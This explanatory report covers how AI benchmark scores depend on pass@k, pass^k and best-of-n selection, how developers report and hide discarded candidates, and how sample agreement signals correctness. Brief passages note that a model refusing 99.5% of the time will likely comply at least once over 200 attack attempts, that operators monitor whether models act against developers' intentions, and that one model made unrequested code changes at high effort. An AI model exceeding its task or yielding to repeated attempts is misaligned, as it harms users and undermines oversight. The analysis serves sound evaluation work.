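Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs that people have checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. They ran 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature ten times each. These are the results for two of the combinations:

| Model and agent software | All five attempts succeed | Single attempt | At least one of five succeeds |
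|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving each bug, it would solve 87.9% of them at least once in five attempts and only 0.5% of them all five times. The measured figures are much closer together, so the agent must nearly always succeed on some bugs and nearly always fail on others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar pattern on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks. On two-thirds of those tasks, a given model succeeds either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time.

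The choice of measure can change which model looks best. *Bank-World* (2026) reports eight attempts by each of three models at 25 banking tasks:

| Model | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all eight times |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 20 | 1 |
| Gemini | 19 | 0 |
| Opus | 17 | 6 |

The models differ in coverage by at most three tasks, which is too few to rank them. Opus's lead in consistency is harder to attribute to chance, and a bank that wanted to run an agent unsupervised would have good reason to prefer Opus.

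Agents can also be consistently wrong. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents on analytical tasks, with three attempts at each task. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it solved each task either all three times or not at all. On another group, 11 of the 13 agents did not solve any task on all three attempts.

Even single-attempt accuracy is noisy if it comes from a single run. For each of the 12 combinations, Bjarnason and colleagues found a difference of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of the ten runs. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation, partly because the hardware and software that run a model introduce small differences. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of these results, two runs of the same agent differ by 3 points or more about 16% of the time. A 3-point improvement measured from one run of each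 version may therefore be due to chance. The researchers recommend running each task several times, calculating beforehand how many runs are needed to detect the expected improvement, and reporting pass@k and pass^k alongside the average.

### Two scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it published two scores for the model on SWE-bench Verified. The main one, 77.2%, was the average of ten single attempts at each of the 500 bugs. The other, 82.0%, came from a form of best-of-n that the company labelled "high compute":

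1. The model made several attempts at each bug in parallel.
2. The system discarded any patch that broke the project's visible regression tests, which check that existing features still work.
3. An internal scoring model chose the best of the remaining patches.

The 82.0% is a selected accuracy. The system submitted one patch per bug without using the hidden tests that determine whether a patch is right. The visible tests could show that a patch had broken something, but usually not that it had fixed the reported bug, so the system relied on the scoring model for that.

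The gain of 4.8 points means the system fixed 24 more bugs. It is about three times the typical standard deviation of a single run, so it is probably real. But Anthropic did not state how many attempts the system made, what they cost, or how often at least one was right. The system could have made four attempts per bug or 400. Without knowing how often at least one attempt was right, nobody outside the company can tell how many correct patches the scoring model failed to select.

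A competing model with a single-attempt score of 80% would be ahead in the only like-for-like comparison, which is with the 77.2%, even though its score is lower than the 82.0%.

### CodeMonkeys, with every figure published

*CodeMonkeys*, which came out in January 2025, gives the information that is missing from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 announcement. Its system also worked on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified, mostly using an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

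1. A smaller open model read every Python file in the project, apart from the tests, and picked out the relevant ones. Claude then ranked these by importance.
2. Claude wrote a test script to reproduce the bug, then a patch, and revised both after seeing what happened when they ran. The system repeated this ten times per bug, which gave ten patches and ten test scripts.
3. The system ran every script on every patch and kept the three patches that passed the most scripts.
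4. Claude wrote new tests to tell those three apart, looked at the results and chose one.

The researchers also tried the selection steps on a second set of candidates. It had five patches per bug, one from their own system and one from each of the top four systems on the public leaderboard.

| Candidates per bug | Random choice | Selected accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten from one system | 45.8% | 57.4% | 69.8% |
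| Five from different systems | 60.9% | 66.2% | 80.8% |

The random-choice figure is the average accuracy of a single candidate. Selection closed 48% of the gap between random choice and coverage for the ten patches, and 27% for the mixed set. On 62 bugs (12.4%), the system had a correct patch among its ten but submitted a wrong one. Without the filter in step 3, having a model choose from all ten patches gave a worse result than taking the patch that passed the most scripts.

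The same ten patches per bug could have produced very different scores, depending on how one was chosen. An oracle's choices would have beaten every entry on the leaderboard at the time, random choices would have missed the top 20, and the actual choices scored just behind the top four. The paper's results table lists the coverage figures in the same column as ordinary scores, but labels them "oracle selection". The researchers also warn that the 80.8% can't be compared directly with the 71.7% reported for OpenAI's o3, because o3 had one attempt and the mixed set had five.

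The whole run cost $2,292, or about $4.60 per bug attempted. Writing the patches took 60% of the money, writing the tests 19%, finding the relevant files 15% and making the final selection 6%. By these figures, one attempt per bug would have cost roughly $530 and fixed 229 bugs, or about $2.30 per bug fixed. The other nine attempts and the selection fixed 58 more, at about $30 each. That is still cheap for a company whose engineers would otherwise spend an hour on each bug.

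### How developers and evaluators report scores in 2026

In 2025, developers often compared scores obtained by different procedures. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* document, some competitors had published two scores for the same test. The higher score came from a majority vote of 64 answers for xAI's Grok models, and from parallel attempts and internal scoring for Anthropic's models. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists the company's own pass@1 result on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad alongside "best of 32" results from the website MathArena. A label like "best of 32" doesn't show whether a verifier or the answer key picked the best answer, so readers have to look up the method.

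Most of the main results that the three companies published in 2026 come from single attempts, often averaged over several runs. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (May 2026) uses pass@1 unless it notes otherwise, and defines "single attempt" as allowing no majority voting or parallel computation. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (February 2026) has the same default but reports pass@8 on one physics benchmark. It uses pass@8 for every model on that benchmark, so the comparison between models is fair, but those scores aren't comparable to the single-attempt scores in the same document.

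A system can generate several solutions in parallel and still report a pass@1 score. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Google's description of the Deep Think version that took the 2025 Olympiad, which explored and combined several possible solutions before giving a final answer. The pass@1 label is accurate in that case because the whole system makes one submission, but it doesn't show how many drafts the system may have written or how much computation it used.

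Anthropic's September 2026 system card averages most results over five trials, with the model at maximum effort, a setting that lets it reason for longer. The score on CritPt, a set of theoretical physics problems, is the average of 16 attempts. The card reports results for teams of agents in a separate section, with curves for time and tokens. On one programming benchmark, a team of five reached a score of 0.6 in half the time a single agent needed, but cost more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, from November, gives scores at each model's highest available effort unless otherwise noted.

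OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from September 2026, reports "the maximum at any effort". This is a kind of best-of-n over effort levels, with the benchmark's answer key as the verifier. Suppose a model has the same true score at five effort levels, and each measured score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the five will be, on average, about 1.7 points above the true score. The bias is smaller when one level is clearly better than the others, or when the developer averages many runs at each level.

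More effort doesn't always give a better score. On the programming benchmark FrontierCode, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort, because at higher effort it made more unrequested changes. The company's headline score for that test is therefore the highest of its scores at several effort levels.

Independent evaluators mostly use simple procedures. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists nine tests in the company's main index. The company runs each test one to five times, and scores four of them by pass@1 and none by coverage. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and continues, up to a published token limit. The procedure has no step for choosing among several patches.

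Evaluators can get different scores even when they use the same measure. Epoch AI upgraded its agent software and token limits in February 2026, and models' scores rose significantly. It also uses only 484 of the benchmark's 500 bugs, because the other 16 did not run reliably on its computers, while OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477. Epoch earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks contain errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A difference of a few points between two high scores therefore means little, whatever procedure produced them.

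### Whether such scores should count

The argument for counting best-of-n scores is that people can pay to get the same results. Anyone with a test suite and a few dollars per bug could have run the *CodeMonkeys* procedure, since its researchers released the code. If a right answer is valuable enough, as with a serious security flaw or a mathematical proof, 1,000 attempts may be a trivial expense, and a single-attempt score then understates what the model can do for someone willing to pay for them.

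The argument against reporting best-of-n scores is that an ordinary request returns only one sample. Most users don't have a verifier, and they can't use a developer's private one. A developer can also raise the score by drawing more samples, and readers may think the model itself has improved. Coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, is even further from what users receive.

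*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, discusses a similar gap. Claude Fable 5 had safety filters that could change what users received, so a score measured without them applied to a version the public couldn't use. The article concludes that evaluators should report both a model's peak score and what a developer can count on in practice.

Selected accuracy is a fair result for a whole system, including the verifier and the compute it uses, and it should be compared with results from systems that use similar compute. Coverage shows researchers how much a better verifier could gain, but it should never be ranked alongside single-attempt scores.

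### Why safety evaluators may want the higher figure

Someone who wants to misuse a model can try many times and keep whatever works. In hacking, the verifier is often easy to run and reliable, because an exploit either gives access to the target or doesn't. Coverage is then close to what an attacker would achieve. According to the OpenAI announcement, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of analysing programs without their source code, in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. An evaluator who relied on the single-attempt score would overestimate how many tasks are beyond Astra's reach, since 12% were unsolved after one attempt but only 0.8% after four.

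The same calculation applies to a model's safeguards. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99.5% of the time, it has a 37% chance of refusing all of 200 independent attempts and a 63% chance of complying at least once. These two figures are the pass^k of safe behaviour and the coverage of unsafe behaviour, which always add up to 100%. An evaluator who reports only the average refusal rate can therefore miss a serious weakness.

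Developers have used different measures for different tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared how developers tried to bring out their models' full abilities. One developer reported pass@12 for hacking challenges and often pass@1 for tests of self-improvement, and scored the majority answer out of 32 for multiple-choice questions about biological risks. Another used pass@5 for long virology questions.

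Coverage can overstate the danger when attackers can't check the candidates. An untrained person who receives 32 different laboratory procedures may have no safe or affordable way to find out which one works. In a cyberattack, failed attempts can also alert the target. In such cases, selected accuracy with a verifier the attacker could realistically have is a better estimate of the danger. If the first failure would end the attack, single-attempt accuracy is better still.

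Coverage also describes only the current model. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k, which describes repeated sampling from that model, neither predicts nor limits its performance after further training. An attacker who can retrain an open model may therefore exceed the measured coverage.

A run of failures also doesn't prove that a model can't do a task. A model with a 31% chance of success per attempt would still fail eight times in a row 5% of the time. To rule out a success rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 300 attempts that all fail. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute recommend reporting results over a range of budgets, which shows whether the success rate is still rising when testing stops.

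### A checklist

Anyone comparing two published scores can ask the same five questions of each:

1. **How many candidates did the system draw?** The *CodeMonkeys* system drew ten per bug, while Anthropic did not give the number behind Claude Sonnet 4.5's 82.0%. If the label is pass@1, check whether the system drafts several solutions before it submits one, and whether the score is an average over several runs.
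2. **What chose the answer?** It may have been a test suite, a vote, a public reward model or a private one. If the verifier is private, outsiders can't check how well it would work on their own problems.
3. **Did the verifier have access to the answers or hidden tests?** If it did, the score is a coverage figure and shows only the most that selection could achieve. The 69.8% in *CodeMonkeys* is of this kind, and the 57.4% is not.
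4. **What did each problem cost?** The total should include discarded candidates and scoring. A reader can then compare it with one attempt by a stronger model, or with one longer attempt by the same model.
5. **Do users get the same procedure?** They may get fewer candidates, a lower effort setting, a different verifier or extra safety filters. If so, the single-attempt score at the setting they will use is the best guide to an ordinary request, and pass^k is the best guide to work that must succeed every time.

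## Why users rarely see the discarded candidates

A best-of-16 system generates 16 answers and shows the user only one. The user often can't tell whether the system chose that answer from 16 or generated only one.

### From the model to the screen

The servers that run the generator first hold the candidates in memory as text. The verifier that reads them may run on another company's computers. After selection, the system can delete the rejected candidates immediately or write them to a log, a stored record that engineers use to find faults.

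Who can read the discarded candidates depends on where the selection happens:

| Where the program chooses | Who could read the discarded candidates | Who pays for them first |
|---|---|---|
| On the model provider's servers | The provider | The provider's customer, through token charges or usage limits |
| On the servers of a company that builds an app on the model | That company and the provider | The app company |
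| On the user's own computer | The user and the provider | The user |

OpenAI's older interface for developers supports the first two arrangements. According to OpenAI's *Create completion* page, the "best_of" setting controls how many answers the servers generate, up to 20, and "n" controls how many they return. With best_of at 20 and n at 1, the developer receives one answer, and OpenAI does not return the other 19. A developer who sets only n can receive up to 128 answers and score them with any verifier. The app's users may still see just one, but the developer can read and keep the rest.

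The best_of setting is true best-of-n, with the generator acting as its own verifier. It returns the answer that OpenAI calls "best", in quotation marks, meaning the one with the highest log probability per token. This is the average logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens. Suppose one answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and another has four tokens at 0.9 and one at 0.4. The averages are −0.14 and −0.27, so the first answer wins. The token at 0.4 might be a surprising but correct figure, so this rule favors predictable wording more than accuracy. The interface now supports only three old models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct.

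Automated monitors may still check text that users never see. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitors all outside use of the model that involves tools for signs that the model is acting against its instructions or its developers' intentions. Inside the company, monitoring covers whole attempts, including the model's private reasoning, and alerts people who can stop a job. If a product ran several agent attempts and kept one, such a monitor would presumably check the discarded ones too, but OpenAI doesn't address that case.

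Companies mostly don't document whether they keep discarded candidates. OpenAI's description of best_of gives no storage period for the answers that best_of doesn't return. Companies have a good reason to keep a record of an agent's discarded attempts, because deleting an attempt doesn't undo what the agent did during it, such as sending an email.

### How hidden reasoning differs

Many current models write a long text, usually called a chain of thought, before they answer. In it, the model may try several approaches and reject some. Products often hide this text or show only a summary, so people can easily confuse it with discarded candidates.

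A discarded candidate is a complete alternative answer, not a step in the chain of thought that led to the answer the user receives. If the generator reasons before it answers, each of 16 candidates has its own chain of thought. A user who saw only the selected candidate's reasoning would learn nothing about the other 15 answers, even if ten of them reached a different conclusion.

### Why the answer can't appear word by word

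Chat products usually stream an answer, displaying each piece of text as the model writes it. Best-of-n rules this out because the system can't choose a winner until the generator has finished all the candidates and the verifier has scored them. OpenAI states that best_of results cannot be streamed.

This makes the delay feel longer than it is. In the example from the section on choosing n, an answer takes 20 seconds on average and the slowest of 16 takes about 29. With a single streamed answer, the user can start reading after perhaps a second. With best-of-16, the screen stays empty for about 29 seconds plus the time for scoring. The user waits roughly 30 times as long to start reading, although the complete answer takes only about 50% longer to arrive.

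If an app streamed the first of 16 candidates and replaced it when the verifier chose another, the text would change while the user was reading it about 94% of the time, because the first candidate is chosen only one time in 16. An app can also reveal the finished winner gradually, but this animation saves no time.

Systems that merge their drafts can still stream the final answer as usual, because a model writes it after the drafts are finished. Sample code in xAI's *Multi Agent* guide, which describes a team of Grok agents, prints a running count of the tokens used for thinking, then prints the final response as it arrives. When an agent system selects a candidate at every turn, the app can also stream partially by displaying each chosen action before the next turn begins.

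Products that use a lot of computation per answer handle the wait in other ways. According to Google's help page for Deep Think, an advanced reasoning mode in its Gemini app, a response may take a few minutes, and the user can leave the chat and get a notification when it is ready. For GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Pro* page recommends a background mode for requests that take several minutes. That page doesn't list streaming as a supported feature, although OpenAI's *Compare models* lists it for the company's most capable standard model.

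In ChatGPT, some GPT-6 answers can begin while the model is still thinking. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* excludes the Pro setting from this feature. That would make sense if Pro had to finish several candidates before choosing one, but OpenAI doesn't give that reason. A single long chain of thought would also delay the answer, so a long wait or a lack of streaming doesn't show that a product uses best-of-n.

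### Who pays for the unseen text

A developer who pays by the token usually pays for the discarded candidates too, even though nobody will read them. OpenAI warns that best_of, the parameter that sets how many candidates to generate, can use up a customer's token quota quickly. If an answer is 200 tokens long, setting best_of to 20 generates about 4,000 tokens. At a temperature of 0, the 20 answers would be nearly identical, so the developer would be paying for almost the same text 20 times.

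xAI's billing rule is the clearest. The company charges for every token that any agent in the team reads or writes, and for every use of a paid tool. Suppose 16 agents write 5,000 tokens each and the final answer is 1,000 tokens long. The developer then pays for 80,000 output tokens, 80 times as many as the user sees. Hidden reasoning works the same way at OpenAI, which counts reasoning tokens towards the bill.

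The price of GPT-5.5 Pro is harder to interpret. OpenAI charges $30 per million input tokens and $180 per million output tokens, both six times the price of GPT-5.5. A system that draws six candidates needs to process the prompt only once, so drawing six candidates wouldn't explain the sixfold input price. OpenAI may instead charge what customers will pay.

For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the extra cost comes from using more tokens. OpenRouter, which sells access to many providers' models, describes Astra Pro as the same underlying model with a setting that uses far more reasoning tokens, so a typical request costs several times as much.

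Subscribers pay a monthly fee for limited use. ChatGPT's $100 Pro plan has a single weekly allowance that covers both GPT-6 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. Google limits how often subscribers can use Deep Think. Subscribers can't tell from either limit how many drafts, if any, go into one answer.

### What companies disclose

To show that a product uses best-of-n, a company would have to state that the product generates several complete answers and returns one of them unchanged. OpenAI says this about its best_of parameter. Companies describe the best-known products of 2025 and 2026 much more vaguely, and some descriptions suggest a different method.

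In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same model with a setting that uses "parallel test time compute". Some work therefore happens in parallel, but OpenAI doesn't specify there whether the system then picks one answer, takes a vote or writes a new answer from the drafts. The product page adds only that the model "uses more compute to think harder" and that its interface allows several rounds of model interaction before a response.

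In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor suggests that outsiders can get fairly close to a Pro model by sampling the ordinary model many times and asking a model to choose the best response. This is best-of-n sampling, but it is a guess about how to imitate the product. The contributor notes that an exact copy is impossible because OpenAI doesn't expose the reasoning texts.

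The selection method also matters for safety. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could change the risks. If Pro does select among candidates, the verifier could change how often Pro refuses requests or gives harmful answers. Outsiders can't judge how well GPT-5.5's results carry over to Pro without knowing the selection method.

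Even less information is available about GPT-6 Pro. OpenAI's help page states that GPT-6 Astra powers it and that it suits difficult tasks and longer workflows. OpenAI's developer guide to Astra lists pro mode, streaming and the coordination of several agents as separate features, but does not establish that pro mode uses the other two. More computation could mean either more candidates or one longer chain of thought.

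Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) describes Gemini Deep Think as a system that generates many ideas at once and considers them together, "even revising or combining different ideas over time". Plain best-of-n does not revise or combine its candidates. When the Gemini 3 version came out in December 2025, Doshi (2025) wrote in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* that it explores several hypotheses simultaneously. 9to5Google's *Google rolling out Gemini 3 Deep Think to AI Ultra* (2025) also quotes the phrase "iterative rounds of reasoning", which again suggests that later rounds build on earlier ones.

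Journalists have sometimes described how Deep Think works more specifically than Google has. OODA Loop's *Google rolls out Gemini Deep Think AI* (2025) describes it as a system of several agents that uses their outputs to choose the best answer. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* compares it to majority voting and to tree-of-thought, a method that explores branches of unfinished solutions. These comparisons are reasonable, but Google hasn't confirmed that Deep Think uses any of these methods.

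Google DeepMind's newer *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* page covers uses and benchmark scores but doesn't explain the method. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, reports that Gemini 4 Carbon was released to AI Ultra subscribers in November 2026, so the published accounts of Deep Think describe older models.

xAI had not published a model card when it launched Grok 4 Heavy. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that several agents worked on the input independently and then compared their findings. The independent work resembles best-of-n, but the comparison could end in choosing one answer, taking a vote or merging the answers.

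xAI's current guide for developers is much more precise, though it covers a model called grok-4.20-multi-agent and doesn't mention Heavy. Four or 16 agents discuss the request, and a leader agent combines their work into a final answer. This is merging. By default, the developer receives only the leader's tool calls and response. The developer can also ask for the other agents' work, but it arrives encrypted. A program can store it and send it back to continue the conversation, but neither the developer nor the user can read it.

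### Reasons for hiding candidates

The only reason any of these companies documents for hiding the discarded candidates is that it saves the reader effort. xAI writes that leaving out the other agents' work keeps the response "clean and focused". At 240 words a minute, sixteen answers of 400 words each take about 27 minutes to read, compared with less than two minutes for one.

The other reasons are inferences from how the systems work. One is that candidates often contradict each other. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and a conflicting one 30% of the time, a set of three candidates contains both answers 63% of the time, and a set of 16 almost always does. A company may worry that customers who saw these contradictions would lose confidence in the product. But the contradictions would also help users judge the model's reliability, so hiding them serves the company better than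 the user.

A company is also responsible for everything it displays. Showing all 16 candidates would undo the protection a good verifier gives against rare dangerous or embarrassing outputs, unless a filter checked each candidate. Such filtering is practical, since OpenAI's older interface already reports, for each answer it returns, whether a content filter removed anything.

Competitors could learn a lot from seeing all the candidates. A winner shown with 15 rejected answers gives them 15 comparisons of the kind developers use to train reward models, and a complete ranking of the 16 gives 120. With enough comparisons, they could imitate the company's verifier as well as its generator. This may be why xAI encrypts the other agents' work, since it could have kept the response tidy by leaving that work out or making it optional. But encryption could also stop developers from altering the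 text before they send it back, and xAI doesn't explain the choice.

Storage and privacy are better reasons for deleting candidates than for hiding them. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes up about 4 kilobytes, so a service that kept 15 discarded answers for each of a billion prompts would need about 60 terabytes. A large company can afford that, although complete agent attempts that include copies of files would take far more space. Privacy may be the bigger concern, since an answer often repeats personal details from the prompt, and the company has to protect and eventually delete every copy it stores. Showing the candidates once to the person who wrote the prompt adds little to that risk.

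### Products that show several answers

Google's Bard, the chatbot that later became Gemini, did show users alternative responses in 2023. *Google’s next Bard update brings ‘more variety’ to drafts* (9to5Google, 2023) describes a "view other drafts" button beside the main reply that showed three responses to the same prompt. That April, Google made the drafts more distinct, to help users expand their "creative explorations", according to *Google Bard adds more variety to drafts* (Search Engine Land, 2023). These announcements don't explain how Bard chose its main reply, so the other drafts may not have been rejected for lower scores.

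That September, Bard also began to show some users two drafts side by side. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Bard With Side By Side Drafts* quotes Google as saying that this was a new way to give feedback and that users could pick a favourite, state no preference or opt out. Google may have used these choices to train a preference reward model, but the quoted announcement mentions only feedback.

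Showing several results makes sense when the user can judge them quickly and better than the verifier. Someone making an invitation can compare four generated pictures in a few seconds, and only that person knows which one suits it. The same is true of a slogan or the opening of a story. In the storytelling game that Nichols and colleagues built, the ranker usually picked something other than the player's favourite.

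Code is a mixed case because a programmer can run two versions and choose the one that is easier to maintain, which a test suite doesn't measure, but reading eight large changes to a project could take longer than writing one. A report reposted on longform.social describes a coding tool from xAI with a parallel view, in which the user compares the agents' outputs by hand. It also mentions traces in the software of an unreleased "arena" mode that might score and rank the outputs automatically. This is second-hand evidence about an unfinished feature, but it would be sensible to combine the two methods by having a verifier reduce the outputs to two or three and letting the programmer choose between them.

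For factual questions, a reliable verifier should choose the answer, because the user is often a worse judge. Someone who asks about the interaction between two medicines probably can't tell which of five confidently worded answers is right, and may pick the most reassuring one.

### The case for showing more

Even when showing one answer is the right default, there are good reasons to make the others available on request. The customer has usually paid for them, and a developer who is billed for 80,000 tokens but can read only 1,000 cannot check whether the rest were useful. Access would also let developers and outside researchers look for the faults described in earlier sections, such as a verifier that discards correct answers because they are short or disagree with the user.

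The arguments for hiding the candidates are much weaker for a developer who asks for them than for a person who wants a quick reply in a chat window. A provider could return them through an optional setting, apply the same safety filter that it uses for the main answer, and delete its own copies after a short time. The n setting in OpenAI's older interface shows that returning several answers is technically simple. The strongest remaining objection is that the candidates could help someone imitate the verifier. A provider could reduce that risk by returning them in random order without scores, although the developer would still know which one was chosen.

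A company that won't release the discarded answers could still say how it produced the one it shows. One line would be enough, such as "the system drew 16 answers, and a reward model chose this one." Users could then at least distinguish best-of-n from a vote, a merged answer or one long attempt, which they can't do from the current descriptions of Deep Think and ChatGPT's Pro modes.

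## What the discarded candidates would tell, and how to use them

Suppose a system draws 16 candidates for a question with one right answer. Nine give answer A, four give B and three give C, and the verifier gives its highest score to one of the Bs. The user sees only B and can't tell that 12 of the 16 candidates gave a different answer.

Choosing B may well have been right, since a good verifier can find a right answer that few candidates give. But the split still affects how far anyone should trust B. Suppose past records show that after a split like this one, A is right 60% of the time, B 20% and C 10%, and all three are wrong in the other 10% of cases. If one of them is right, the verifier chooses it 70% of the time and each of the others 15%. If none is right, it chooses each equally often. Bayes' rule then gives these chances:

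| The verifier chooses | Chance that A is right | Chance that B is right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 6% |
| B | 32% | 50% |

When the verifier chooses B, B is still the best answer to return, but it is right only half the time, compared with 84% when the verifier chooses A. The user can't tell which of the two happened.

### How well agreement predicts correctness

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of candidates that give the returned answer. The formula in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) counts the returned answer itself, so B gets 4/16, or 25%. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) leaves it out, which gives 3/15, or 20%. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) had suggested using agreement to estimate uncertainty.

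Free-text answers have to be grouped by meaning first, because two answers can use different words and mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. They then calculated the entropy of the groups, which is −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers. For the 9–4–3 split the entropy is 0.98 nats, compared with 0 if all 16 candidates agree and 2.77 if all 16 differ. The entropy is the same whether the system returns A or B, so for best-of-n, where the verifier can overrule the majority, the share of candidates that support the returned answer is more informative.

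The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Over 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while a method that asks the model whether its answer is true averaged 0.698. Some of semantic entropy's failures came from how it grouped answers. For example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service began, though most people would have accepted either.

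Agreement does less well in some later comparisons. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and had them state their confidence with each answer. Stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other, while agreement with three extra samples reached 0.765 and 0.790. The size of the gap is uncertain because three samples can give only four levels of agreement and the models made nine and eight errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested harder science questions and found that neither signal was clearly better.

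*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* found that agreement and correctness rise together across 36 combinations of model and dataset. Even where they do, 80% agreement does not mean an 80% chance of being right. Agreement also depends on the temperature, since a lower temperature makes the candidates more alike without making them more accurate. To get a probability, a developer has to check a few hundred answers and record how often those at each level of agreement were right.

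One advantage of best-of-n is that the system has already generated its candidates, so it only has to compare them to measure agreement. A system that normally draws one answer must first generate extra samples, though *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) gives a way to estimate semantic entropy with 41% fewer of them.

### Errors that every candidate shares

If the candidates disagree, some of them are wrong, at least when the question has only one right answer. Unanimous agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because they all come from the same model and may share a misconception. In the trivia experiment by Meyer and colleagues, all the extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

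In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from the Qwen and Llama families for self-consistent errors, in which the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all gave the same wrong answer, even if worded differently. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent ones. If that trend holds, checking whether samples agree will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

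Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. This drop is expected, because an error that every sample repeats has almost no entropy. More surprisingly, other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors, including classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. Adding a classifier that read a second model's activations improved detection in all eight tests.

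Ding's audit shows how often unanimity can mislead on hard questions. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question, 265,000 in total, from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. The rank correlation between agreement among samples and whether the majority answer was correct was always positive, but it ranged from 0.20 to only 0.59.

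GPT-4.1, the largest model, gave the least useful signal on GPQA. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and in those cases the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini did better when prompted to reason first, with an error rate of 28% at the same level of agreement. These models are old, and some GPQA questions may have wrong answer keys, which would exaggerate the problem. But Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of newer Claude models, which reason before they answer. At least 80% of Claude Opus 4.7's samples agreed on 88% of 48 questions, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. For the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error rate was 20%.

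Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of questions. A developer can reduce this effect by shuffling the options separately for each candidate and comparing the content of the chosen options instead of their letters.

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and the evidence on that is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Tan and colleagues also counted questions that the second model got right. A second model will often expose an error, but if it agrees with the first on a hard question, both may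 still be wrong.

### What the generator does without the verifier

Discarded candidates also contain evidence about the generator. If 30% of its answers have a certain fault, and the verifier always ranks faulty answers below sound ones, a best-of-16 system returns a faulty answer only about four times in a billion. A team that reads 1,000 returned answers will almost certainly find no faults, but it will find about 4,800 faulty answers if it reads all 16,000 candidates from which those were chosen.

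In this example, the system's good record depends entirely on the verifier. If the company replaces the verifier with one that ignores the fault, or saves money by drawing only one answer, the fault rate returns to 30% even though the model hasn't changed. An attacker who finds wording that makes faulty answers score well can push the rate above 30%. A safety test of the whole system with the old verifier in place would not reveal these risks.

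Reading all the candidates also gives much stronger evidence that a fault is rare. Setting the coverage formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 95% gives the largest fault rate p that is still consistent with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Candidates examined, none with the fault | 95% upper limit on the fault's rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
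| 300 | 1.0% |

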